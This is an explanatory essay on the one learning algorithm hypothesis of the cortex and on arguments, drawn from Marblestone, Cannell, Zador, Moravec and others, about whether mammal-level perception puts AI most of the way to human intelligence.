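# The one learning algorithm hypothesis and the distance from mammal-level perception to human intelligence

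## What the one learning algorithm hypothesis says

The one learning algorithm hypothesis is the claim that a single general learning method, or a very small number of them, accounts for most of what a brain learns, from seeing and hearing to moving and speaking. Most versions concern the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The opposing view is that the brain has many purpose-built mechanisms, such as one for recognising faces and another for grammar. Neuroscientists have argued about this on and off since the 1970s without settling it. Some people have concluded from the hypothesis that a developer whose system could see as well as an ordinary mammal would already have done most of the work towards human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person.

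### The cortex and its synapses

The human neocortex ("cortex" below) is a folded sheet two to three millimetres thick. It holds between twenty and thirty billion neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. It has six layers, which differ in how densely the cells are packed, what types of cell they contain and where their connections lead. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and arrive mostly in the fourth layer. Cells in the second and third layers send signals to other parts of the cortex, and large cells in the fifth layer send signals to structures beneath it.

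The cortical sheet looks much the same all over to the naked eye, but different parts of it do different jobs. Neuroscientists divide it into areas, each with its own inputs and typical function. The primary visual area, V1, receives signals that began in the eyes, and its cells respond to short edges, small movements and basic colour. V1 feeds areas whose cells respond to shapes, and those feed areas whose cells respond to whole objects such as faces or tools. Hearing, touch and movement have similar chains of areas, and the movement chain ends in commands to the spinal cord. Signals run in both directions along all of these chains, with more fibres running back towards the senses than away from them. Injuries make the division of labour obvious. A stroke in Broca's area, in the left frontal part of the cortex, can ruin a person's grammar but leave their vocabulary intact, and damage to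 the fusiform gyrus can leave someone unable to recognise their mother's face.

Everyone agrees that the adult cortex is specialised, but they disagree about what causes the specialisation. Each area might have its own machinery, or all areas might have the same machinery and differ because they receive different signals.

On either view, much of learning happens at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse travels down its output fibre and, at each synapse, makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. A typical large cortical neuron has several thousand synapses, and their strengths change with use. In the simplest kind of change, called Hebbian learning after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire at nearly the same moment. Hebbian learning is an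 example of a learning rule, a procedure by which experience changes the connections between neurons. A circuit's computation is what it does with its input from moment to moment. Much of the confusion about "the brain's algorithm" comes from using "algorithm" for both the learning rule and the computation.

### Three claims under one name

In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Karnofsky asked whether he could respectably suggest that the brain does most of its important work with a small number of basic algorithms. He ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and was drafting a blog post on transformative AI. Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher at MIT and a scientific adviser to the project, replied that the answer depends on what "algorithm" means, and he offered three interpretations for the cortex.

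One reading is that every area performs a common computation, processing its data in the same way in real time, so that V1 and Broca's area run the same procedure on different signals. A common learning rule is a weaker claim. Experience shapes the circuits in a similar way everywhere, but the resulting circuits may do quite different things. Marblestone compared this to artificial neural networks. Engineers usually train an entire network with backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the layers to work out which connections should change, and the trained network can still contain a huge number of different computations. The last reading is a common communication interface. The areas may differ in circuitry, learning rule and computation, and share only the way they exchange signals, much as programs from different companies can open the same file.

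Marblestone found these increasingly plausible in that order, from the common computation to the common interface, though he gave this as a personal opinion. The order is partly explained by the fact that a claim is more likely to be true if it requires the areas to have less in common.

He also questioned the word "small". Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the rest of the brain would still need explaining. The basal ganglia seem heavily involved in decisions and in learning from reward, the thalamus in routing signals over long distances, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. He guessed that "small" might mean 20 processes rather than one. He would still call 20 or 30 fundamental processes a small number, because researchers could realistically hope to understand them all, including how they interact, and use that knowledge to build AI. This standard is much looser than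 the phrase "one learning algorithm" suggests, so it matters which standard a writer discussing the hypothesis has in mind.

People often add a further claim to the hypothesis, cortical uniformity, which holds that all cortical areas share essentially the same circuit and operation. One can reject uniformity and still believe in a small number of algorithms, as Marblestone tentatively did. He had recently questioned uniformity in an essay with Gary Marcus and Tom Dean. He suspected that cortical areas resemble one another the way a hand resembles a foot, in that related genetic programs produce meaningfully different results. But he also thought that one powerful and fairly generic learning rule might train all of them, with local differences determining what each area is trained to achieve. He called the number of algorithms one of the most important open questions in neuroscience, and noted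 that in 2016 there were no detailed wiring maps across cortical areas that could settle it.

### How one rule can produce different skills

It may seem odd that a single rule could be responsible for abilities as different as sight and speech. The smallest example that shows how this could work has one neuron, two inputs and a rule that the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja published in 1982:

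Δw = ηy(x − yw)

Here x is the pair of input signals (x₁, x₂) at some moment, and w is the pair of connection strengths, or weights, (w₁, w₂). The neuron's output y is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The small positive number η (eta) sets how far any one experience moves the weights, and Δw is the resulting change in them.

Multiplied out, the rule has two parts. The first, ηyx, is Hebb's idea that a weight rises when its input and the neuron's output are high together. On its own, this would make the weights grow forever. The second, −ηy²w, shrinks the weights in proportion to their current size, and does so faster when the output is large. The two parts balance when the weights, treated as an arrow in the plane, have length 1. Each connection needs only its own input, its own strength and the neuron's output, all of which could plausibly be available at a real synapse.

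Two identical neurons that follow the same rule can develop different weights if their inputs are correlated differently. In this example, each neuron has two inputs, each with mean zero and variance 2. Neuron A's inputs tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 1, while neuron B's tend to move in opposite directions, with a covariance of −1. The covariance matrices are therefore [[2,1],[1,2]] for A and [[2,−1],[−1,2]] for B. Both neurons start at w = (1, 0), so only the first input affects the output at first. For a typical A input of (1, 1), the output is 1 and the bracket x − yw is (0, 1), so the second weight increases. For a typical B input of (1, −1), the output is also 1, but the bracket is (0, −1), so the second weight decreases.

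The average change over many inputs determines where the weights end up. If C is the covariance matrix, that average is η(Cw − (wᵀCw)w). Apart from the useless case where both weights are zero, it is zero only when w has length 1 and is an eigenvector of C, meaning that C stretches w without turning it. For A, there are two such directions: C stretches (0.71, 0.71) by a factor of 3 and (0.71, −0.71) by a factor of 1. Only the direction with the larger factor is stable, since any small nudge away from the other one grows, so A settles on (0.71, 0.71). For B the factors are swapped, so it settles on (0.71, −0.71). The overall sign depends on the starting point. A neuron that began at (−1, 0) would finish with both signs reversed, but its weights would represent the same pattern.

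A now computes 0.71(x₁ + x₂), what its inputs have in common, and B computes 0.71(x₁ − x₂), the contrast between them. This difference came entirely from the data. If the inputs were light readings from two neighbouring patches of a scene, A would measure overall brightness and B would detect an edge.

The claim that two circuits share a computation has content only to the extent that the shared description is detailed, because almost any two circuits do the same thing under a vague enough description. A and B share a learning rule, and they also share a computation in the sense that both take a weighted sum, but that description is vague.

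The example is also limited, because a neuron that follows Oja's rule can find only the strongest pattern of this simple kind in its input. Learning in a network with many layers generally raises the harder problem of credit assignment, which is working out which connections caused an error and should change. The example shows that one rule can produce different skills, but it would take experiments to find out whether the cortex works this way.

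### Mountcastle, Hawkins and Ng

The idea entered neuroscience through anatomy. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits Vernon Mountcastle of Johns Hopkins University with discovering in 1957 that the cortex consists of vertical columns of cooperating nerve cells. The areas that handle sound, touch, movement and language all have much the same layers, cell types and internal connections. In a 1978 essay, "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function", Mountcastle proposed that they therefore carry out the same basic operation, and that an area is visual or motor because of what it connects to. He thought this also explained the small differences between areas that anatomists had long catalogued. He wrote that his idea was unrelated to Karl Lashley's older doctrine of "equipotentiality", which held roughly that any piece of cortex can stand in for any other.

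Mountcastle made a claim about processing, which in Marblestone's terms makes it a claim about a common computation. The word "algorithm" came later, from Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and entrepreneur whose book *On Intelligence* (2004) called Mountcastle's essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience". Hawkins wrote that Mountcastle had concluded there was a common algorithm in all cortical regions. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle spoke only of a similar "processing" function. The difference matters because an engineer could write down an algorithm and run it on another machine, which is what Hawkins wanted to do. He argued that a system of cortical regions, connected in a suitable hierarchy and given a stream of input, will learn about its surroundings. An intelligent machine would therefore not need human senses and could work from radar or sonar instead.

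Hawkins added evidence about learning to Mountcastle's evidence about structure. He noted that literate adults have a visual area that seems specialised for letters and digits, though writing is far too recent for evolution to have prepared one. He also cited surgery on newborn ferrets that sent signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, where working visual pathways then developed. Marblestone thought that Hawkins conflated the computation with the learning rule, and Hawkins did support a thesis about what cortical tissue does partly with facts about how the tissue learns. Hawkins later developed a specific theory of the algorithm. Karnofsky's understanding was that the idea had fallen out of favour after the 1970s until Hawkins revived it. Marblestone found that history plausible but would not vouch for it.

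Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, did the most to bring the idea to people who build AI. His lecture slides *Deep Learning* describe two rewiring experiments under the heading "The 'one learning algorithm' hypothesis". In one, auditory cortex "learns to see", and in the other, the cortex for touch does. It is unclear whether Ng coined the phrase. In a recorded lecture, *Neurons and the Brain*, he contrasted a brain that runs a thousand different programs with one that uses a single learning algorithm, and he told students that this was just a hypothesis. The slides for his machine learning course, *Neural Networks*, have the same heading. According to LittleSis, an online database of influential people, Ng taught a machine learning class called ml-class in the autumn of 2011, on a forerunner of the online education platform Coursera. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern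 neural network research, also taught the idea. In a lecture from his online course on neural networks, he argued that the cortex looks much the same all over and so probably contains a flexible, universal learning algorithm.

Ng had a practical reason to care about the hypothesis, which was that he wanted programs to learn for themselves which features to look for. Engineers at the time designed these features by hand, with separate sets for images, sound and text, and this took expert knowledge and a great deal of time. One of Ng's examples was sparse coding, a method that looks for a small set of elements from which it can build any input using only a few at a time. On small patches of photographs, it learns edges much like those that cells in V1 respond to. Other researchers had applied the same method to recorded sound and, as with Oja's rule, the different input produced different elements,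 in this case ones suited to audio.

Ng drew a claim about learning from the animal experiments, and it needs different support from Mountcastle's claim about processing. Two areas that look alike under the microscope might still follow different learning rules because, as Marblestone warned, biology has many ways of adjusting a circuit that would be invisible at the level of detail where the cortex looks uniform. Two areas that do different things might also have learned to do them by the same rule, as neurons A and B did.

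### The hypothesis and the distance to human-level AI

None of these claims implies how far off human-level AI is. Even if one rule trains the entire cortex, a developer who wanted to copy it would have to find it, and Ng told students in a later course that he didn't think anyone knew what it was. The developer would also need the right starting connections, which Mountcastle and Hawkins both attributed to the genes, and the right experience, since Oja's rule produces no skill without inputs and a different skill for each kind of input. The developer would also have to account for whatever the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and the rest of the brain contribute. Any of these steps might be easy or very hard, and the hypothesis offers no way to tell which. Ng said in his slides that deep learning was the "best shot at progress towards real AI", but that isn't an estimate of the time remaining.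 In the later course he still treated the hypothesis as a reason for hope, while acknowledging that human-level AI could take decades or even centuries.

Human-level AI could also be close even if the hypothesis is false. Researchers might be able to work out twenty or thirty algorithms, and engineers can use methods that no brain uses. Concluding from the hypothesis that human-level AI is close requires further premises about how much of human intelligence an ordinary mammal's vision already involves, and about what a human brain has that a cat's lacks.

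## The argument that mammal-level vision is most of the way to human-level AI

At its strongest, the argument takes the one learning algorithm hypothesis as its first premise and adds three others:

1. The cortex learns almost everything it does by one general method.
2. A developer can match the vision of an ordinary mammal only by finding that method or another that is just as general.
3. The human cortex differs from the cortex of other mammals mainly in its size and in the training it gets.
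4. Making a system larger and training it for longer is a small job compared with finding the method by which it learns.

If all four are true, a developer whose system sees as well as a cat already has the main ingredient of human intelligence. The remaining work is mostly to scale the system up with bigger networks, more experience and enough computers for both.

The premises concern only the cortex, so a supporter must also claim that the rest of the brain is easy to imitate, or that the same general method could learn to do its work.

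A further step extends the argument to superhuman AI. The skull limits the size of a human brain, and each person has to learn everything afresh. Developers could make a machine larger, run it faster and copy it, with everything it has learned, onto as many computers as they can afford. A thousand copies of a skilled engineer, each working ten times as fast, would get through far more work than any person, though no copy would understand anything the original couldn't. A larger machine would understand more only if the method keeps improving beyond the human scale, and human brains provide no evidence about that. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, added that machines will probably reach human performance at different jobs at different times. By the time they match people at the last job, they will probably be far better than people at many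 of the others.

No published work seems to state the whole argument, so these premises are reconstructed from the work of people who defended parts of it. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum Less Wrong, comes closest. Cannell defended something like premises 1, 3 and 4, but he used computing power as the milestone rather than vision.

### One method behind everything the cortex learns

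Cannell called his view the "universal learner" hypothesis and presented it as a new name for the one learning algorithm hypothesis. He held that genes supply a learning and reward system, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. His version covers more than the cortex. He held that the basal ganglia learn to route signals between cortical areas, and compared them to a computer's central processor.

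Besides the rewiring experiments, Cannell relied on evidence from computing. Many learning algorithms, including sparse coding, develop features like those in the cortex when trained on suitable data. He called this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". It shows that genes need not specify such features one by one, but it falls well short of a proof. If many different algorithms learn to detect the edges that V1 responds to, then finding edge detectors in V1 doesn't establish which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether the areas for hearing use the same one.

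Alex Zhu made a more careful argument from machine learning in 2020, when he was weighing the uniformity of the cortex as one input to his AI forecast. He pointed out that the cortex could adapt to whatever signals it receives without containing a general learner. It might hold a separate built-in program for each kind of signal and switch on the appropriate one, much as a stem cell becomes different types of cell depending on its surroundings. He had once thought this explanation more likely, because recognising an image, producing a sentence and choosing a move in Go seemed so different that each might need its own complicated machinery.

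Deep learning changed Zhu's mind after large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data matched or exceeded human performance in image classification, speech synthesis and Go. Go surprised him most, because a strong player's intuitive judgment of a position condenses a lot of strategy, and a small change to the board can overturn that judgment. He concluded that the simplest explanation of the cortex's flexibility was that the whole cortex runs a general learning algorithm.

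Zhu argued that deep learning had shown that powerful general methods exist, which makes it more likely that evolution found one. He did not claim that the cortex works like an artificial neural network. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but even with a general method available, evolution may have had good reasons to build in what every generation of an animal needs to know. Zhu also accepted that his conclusion depends on how closely the "intuition" of artificial neural networks resembles human intuition.

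Karnofsky was more cautious than either of them. In the blog post he was drafting when he wrote to Marblestone, he judged that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with a few general methods, many specialised ones, or anything in between.

### Whether good vision requires a general method

Premise 2 connects a theory of the brain to an engineering milestone. A similar claim came up on 27 October 2013, when staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, met Karnofsky and two young researchers to discuss the institute's strategy. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so an argument shouldn't depend much on its exact wording.

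The group was arguing about whether developers have to design safety into an AI from the start. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the others to imagine that someone, probably Google, had built a system with about the visual ability of the human cortex. He thought this might happen within 10 or 20 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, interrupted to ask whether the system was "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the brain. According to MIRI's transcript, he found it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing. If the engineers had got their system "the human way", he would expect much more strongly that it would generalise to other tasks.

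Amodei replied that nobody would know how close the system's method was to the human one until they tried it on other things. He assumed for the sake of argument that its designers had not drawn on neuroscience, but said they might have ended up near the human method by default, perhaps because it was the obvious one. Yudkowsky took this to mean "specialized vision", and the conversation returned to safety.

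Yudkowsky's remark supports much less than the full argument. It applies only to a system that learned to see as the cortex does. He thought Google might succeed in some other way, which premise 2 rules out. He also didn't estimate how much work would remain. When Amodei asked whether he would put such a visual module into a safe AI, Yudkowsky was basically happy to if its learning algorithm was well understood, but he wasn't sure how much anyone could do with it.

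Later in the conversation he mentioned Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov without reasoning anything like him. He used it to illustrate how alien a machine's thinking can be, but the example also counts against premise 2, because it shows that a machine can match a human ability by a method that is useless for most other things.

Vision might be less open to this kind of shortcut than chess, because the physical world is much more varied than a chessboard. The labour that went into the hand-designed visual features Ng wanted to replace suggests this. But even a system that learns its features can have assumptions about pictures built into its structure. Convolutional neural networks, which drove much of the early progress in machine vision, apply copies of the same artificial neuron all over an image. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei,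 and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) explains that this design assumes that if cat fur looks a certain way in one part of a picture, it looks that way in other parts too. The assumption is sensible for photographs but poor for a spreadsheet in which every column means something different. A developer who had matched a mammal's vision might therefore have a general learning rule inside a network designed for images, and it could be hard to tell how much each contributed to the success.

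A commenter on Cannell's essay raised a related objection. The systems of 2015 needed enormous collections of labelled images to recognise objects well, or days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while people learn from far fewer examples. The commenter inferred that people begin with stronger built-in expectations about the world. If so, a developer might match an animal's vision with a method that needs too many examples to be much use where examples are scarce.

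The argument also depends heavily on what counts as matching a mammal. Labelling photographs is a much smaller achievement than judging a jump in an unfamiliar garden, as a cat can. The more abilities the standard includes, such as predicting how objects will move or recognising a new one after a single look, the harder it is to imagine a narrow method meeting it. A higher standard therefore makes Premise 2 more plausible, but it is also harder to reach, and a company with an excellent image classifier may not have reached it. The product Amodei imagined was somewhere in between, since it could fly a plane or let a robot find its way around.

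### From a mammal's cortex to a human one

Cannell's best argument for premise 3 is that a genome can't specify every connection in a large brain. Genes can do this for a brain with a thousand neurons or fewer, but with billions of neurons they lay out large modules and let simple, repeated steps of growth fill them in. A module can therefore be huge without having taken much design. Human V1 contains about 200 million neurons, but Cannell saw no reason to think that its initial plan was more complex than that of any other part of the brain. On this account, evolution could enlarge a mammal's cortex without redesigning it. Cannell later went further and said that a mouse's brain has all the core components of the human brain on a much smaller scale.

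The genome argument shows that enlarging a brain takes little genetic change, but not that enlargement was the only change. A few small genetic changes could also have altered how human neurons connect or learn, and these would fit just as easily into a limited genome. Only comparisons of actual brains can settle whether this happened.

Even someone who accepts premise 3 may doubt that it leaves little to do. In an exchange after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a critic granted Cannell that the learning algorithm and architecture are simple, but argued that what matters is what the learner ends up learning. Depending on its size and training, a brain might learn a collection of narrow skills or a general way of reasoning. Cannell agreed that brains learn new cognitive algorithms from experience, but held that a universal learner gains new abilities automatically as it grows, as long as it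 has a suitable environment.

Meeting that condition about the environment could take a great deal of work. Children grow up with language and knowledge that earlier generations took thousands of years to accumulate. Cannell himself wrote that the adult mind, measured as algorithmic information, is "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct", though he showed no calculation for the figure. If he is roughly right, a developer with the brain's learning rule and a human-sized network would still need to supply nearly all the content of a human mind. This may not be very hard, since people have written down so much of their culture. But it is a separate task from building a good visual system, and an animal's vision offers little evidence about how hard it is.

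### What "most of the way" could measure

"Most of the way" could refer to research insight, computing power or calendar time, and these can give very different answers. In machine vision, for example, convolutional networks had existed for about two decades when a 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set off the excitement about them. According to Open Philanthropy, the difference was that researchers were building much larger networks and running them on large numbers of graphics processors. In the 1990s, then, the field already had much of the insight it needed, but it had only a small part of the computing power and was about twenty years away from the 2012 result.

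Cannell's figures allow a similar calculation for the whole brain. He wrote in 2015 that a single graphics processor could train and run a network with around 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. He put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. By this crude count, a developer with one processor and the right algorithm would have needed no further insight, only 10,000 times as much hardware. Cannell found this encouraging because a large organisation can buy many processors. He expected that human-level AI could arrive around the time developers could train brain-sized networks, and that it might appear suddenly. He also endorsed the economist Robin Hanson's view, which is close to premise 4, that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing resources, with new architecture playing a minor part.

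Muehlhauser put very little weight on forecasts of this kind. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. Computers had probably long matched the raw power of a honeybee's brain, yet nobody could build tiny robots that fend for themselves outside a laboratory as bees do. But if software is the bottleneck, finding the brain's learning method would matter more. Muehlhauser listed a neuroscience breakthrough that revealed the brain's algorithms for general intelligence among the events that could upset existing forecasts. He gave 70% odds that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away, and called even that estimate unstable.

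In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that researchers could reach transformative AI by exploring deep learning further, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs as important and general as deep learning itself. By "transformative" he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which might not require every human ability. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10% or more. By 2016, machine vision had already matched or beaten people at some tasks, so it had roughly reached the argument's milestone of mammal-level vision, at least on its easier reading. Karnofsky took the idea of a few general algorithms seriously, but still allowed that several major discoveries might remain.

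The distance to human-level AI can also be measured in engineering labour, and much of that labour can remain even when few new insights are needed. Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt told Open Philanthropy that, given the visual processing of 2015, no deep algorithmic obstacle prevented the automation of most manufacturing, but companies would have to solve an extremely difficult engineering problem differently for each application. They also noted that the benefits rise steeply between automating 90% of a job and automating all of it, so a developer could reproduce most of a human worker's abilities and still have only a small fraction of the economic value.

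Anyone who says "most of the way to human-level AI" also has to define human-level AI. Muehlhauser suggested one precise standard, under which a machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after no more than six months of training for each, at no more than 10,000 times the cost of a human. A developer might meet this standard years before building a machine that companies would choose over an employee.

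The argument most directly supports the claim about insight, since premises 1 to 3 all concern what the developer has discovered. Premise 4 is needed to get from that discovery to a forecast about effort or time. Someone could accept the first three premises and still think that paying for the computing power, collecting the training data and making the system reliable would take decades.

### How likely the whole argument is to be right

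An argument with several uncertain premises is weaker than any one of them. As an illustration, if the four premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The premises probably aren't independent, though. If the cortex uses one general method, evolution had less specialised machinery to change on the way to humans, which makes it more plausible that size and training account for most of the difference. The correct calculation therefore multiplies the probability of premise 1 by the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. If premise 1 has a 50% chance and each later premise has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the result is 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. These figures are also invented, but they show that moderate correlation can quadruple the answer.

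The result also depends on how someone divides up the argument. Splitting premise 2 into two claims and giving each an independent 50% chance would halve the total, even with no new evidence about vision.

The conclusion could still be true if one of the premises is false. Suppose that the four premises have a 6.25% chance of all being true, and that if any of them fails, there is still a 30% chance that mammal-level vision is most of the way to human-level AI for some other reason. The overall probability is then 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.3, or about 34%, most of which comes from the other reasons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador's argument about mice could be one such reason. He treats the abilities that people share with animals as the hard part of intelligence, without assuming that a single algorithm produces them.

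## The argument that animal abilities are most of the work even without a single algorithm

Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that if AI ever matches a mouse's intelligence, human intelligence "may be only a small step away". His conclusion is close to Cannell's, but his reasons are nearly the opposite. Cannell thought that brains become capable by learning almost everything with one general method, whereas Zador thinks that most animal behaviour comes from structure already in place at birth. He thinks this structure, more than any undiscovered learning algorithm, explains why young animals learn so fast.

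### What animals can do without learning

Zador began by comparing children with a system that answers questions about pictures, which engineers had trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to collect as many answers. Children don't do this, so many researchers concluded that people learn mainly without labels, by finding regularities in what they see and hear. One of them was Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks.

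Zador replied that most animals have far less time to learn than children do. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders hunt from the start. He doubted that even a very clever algorithm could learn these skills from so little experience.

Zador's best evidence comes from experiments that separate inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador also gave an evolutionary reason to expect abilities to be inherited. Suppose one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while a competitor has 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will lose fewer young and reproduce sooner. Learning is worth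 the delay only when it makes the adults better, for example by letting each animal find out where the local fruit grows.

He did not deny that animals learn. Rat pups start to form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems innate, but what goes into each map depends on the place.

A defender of the one learning algorithm hypothesis can accept much of this by assigning innate behaviours to older structures beneath the cortex. Zador himself leaned towards something like cortical uniformity. He noted that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, and suggested that one standard circuit, with perhaps only minor variations, supports many different tasks. But he rejected the idea that the brain starts out blank and learns everything.

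### The genomic bottleneck

If so much is innate, the genome has to encode it. For a very small brain, it could list every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes log₂ 302, or just over 8 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, so listing where every synapse leads would take about 58,000 bits. Zador's lecture slides *Critique of Pure Learning* put the worm's genome at roughly 100 million bits, far more than this list would need.

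The same calculation for a human brain, with the figures from Zador's paper, comes out very differently:

- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses.
- Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.
- A full list of connections therefore takes 37 × 10¹⁴, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, and the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte.

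The list is about 600,000 times too long. Zador put the shortfall at a factor of at least a million. These figures give slightly less, but 1,000 synapses per neuron is a low estimate, and several thousand would take the factor past a million. Even with the low estimate, the genome has only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses, and it also has to describe the rest of the body.

Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. He inferred that the genome of a large-brained animal contains rules for wiring its brain, because a rule can be much shorter than what it produces. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, would wire a grid of any size. Repeating a standard circuit across the cortex would save space in the same way. He also suspected that the limit is useful, because short rules have to leave out details that suit only one situation, and so may work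 better in new ones. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so it seems physically possible for the human genome to have been larger.

Cannell had also argued that genes can't specify every connection in a large brain, but he took this as support for a universal learner. The arithmetic doesn't favour either view. Six billion bits are too few to list every connection, but they could hold many compact rules for innate skills, a general learning method, or both. Evidence for how much is innate has to come from elsewhere, such as the deer mice.

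Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov showed that short rules can produce a useful skill. According to Zador's slides, they trained an ordinary neural network and then fitted a much smaller network, the "genome", to its weights. The small network estimates the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The researchers could then use it to generate a new copy of the large network and test that copy before any further training. For a network that plays the video game *Beam Rider*, a genome of 9,994 numbers replaced 3,295,915, a 330-fold compression, and new copies still performed well at up to 3,600-fold compression. These networks are small, and the compression is far short of the 600,000-fold that a human genome would need. But the result makes it easier to believe that a genome could pass on skills without specifying each connection.

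### From a mouse to a person

Zador relied on evolutionary history to judge how far a mouse is from a person, since the genomic bottleneck doesn't establish this. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, and the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place when the first placental mammals arose about 100 million years ago. Modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Zador also knew of no evidence that the human brain works on a fundamentally different principle from a mouse's. He concluded that language and reasoning may be relatively easy to add to a solid foundation, and that the gap between mouse and human might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and the mouse.

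Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had made a similar argument in 1988. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people find abstract thought difficult only because they haven't had long to get good at it. His argument drew on the observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

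Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, wanted AI researchers to work less on manipulating symbols and more on machines that sense and move. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he inferred from the timeline of evolution that language, reason and expert knowledge are all "rather simple" once an animal can move around and react in a changing world. By his dates, single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. The immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. The last 18 million years are about 3% of the time since the first vertebrates.

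Brooks considered another explanation, that evolution sped up because symbols were the key invention. If so, AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his own, which linked sensing closely to action. That was reasonable evidence about robots in 1990, but it doesn't establish that a machine needs a body to write a proof or a computer program.

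Moravec argues both that perception and movement are harder to build than abstract thought and that abstract thought works only when it rests on them. If only the first claim is true, mouse-level AI would not be a necessary stage, and developers might automate a great deal of intellectual work without ever building it. The record of machine learning can show whether machines mastered abstract work before animal skills.

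Perception might also be hard mainly because it takes a lot of computing. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* reports that people in AI laboratories commonly believed the right program could give an ordinary computer any human skill. Researchers in vision and robotics had a different impression, since a single image filled the memory of a computer that performed a million instructions a second, and a serious analysis of it took hours. If computing power was the main obstacle, animal abilities could account for most of the computing needed for human intelligence but a much smaller share of the ideas.

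The step from mouse to person also has to include whatever makes human culture possible. Zador argued in his slides that other animals learn about as well as people do, and that people succeed because they pass on what they know through speech and writing. Culture gets round the genomic bottleneck because it can carry far more information than the genome. But mice don't accumulate a culture. In the same slides, Zador contrasts Koko, a gorilla who learned about 1,000 signs but no syntax, with humans, who have specialised language areas. His small step therefore has to include the ability to use language, which he thinks is easy to build mainly because it evolved recently.

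### Whether a long history means a hard problem

By Brooks's dates, more than 80% of the history of life came before the first vertebrates. If elapsed time measured difficulty, the hardest part of building an intelligent machine would be the chemistry of single cells, which AI developers can ignore. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. A defender of the timeline can count only from the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. But natural selection also shaped many traits in that period that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as defences against parasites.

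Natural selection was also not directed towards abstract thought. As Shulman and Bostrom noted, greater intelligence can require more energy and delay an animal's maturity, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Abstract thought may therefore have evolved late because its benefits seldom outweighed these drawbacks, rather than because it first required hundreds of millions of years of evolution in perception. This objection weakens only part of the argument. If abstract thought evolved quickly once it was advantageous, that still suggests that adding it to an ape's brain takes relatively little.

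Counting individuals rather than years supports Zador's argument. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at fewer than 10 million. If the human line never exceeded that number in the six million years since it split from the chimpanzee line, and a generation lasted 20 years, it contained at most about three trillion individuals. Before the split, natural selection had acted on quadrillions of animals. With so few individuals in so short a time, it probably couldn't have produced a long series of complicated new designs, but it could have produced one or two changes with very large effects.

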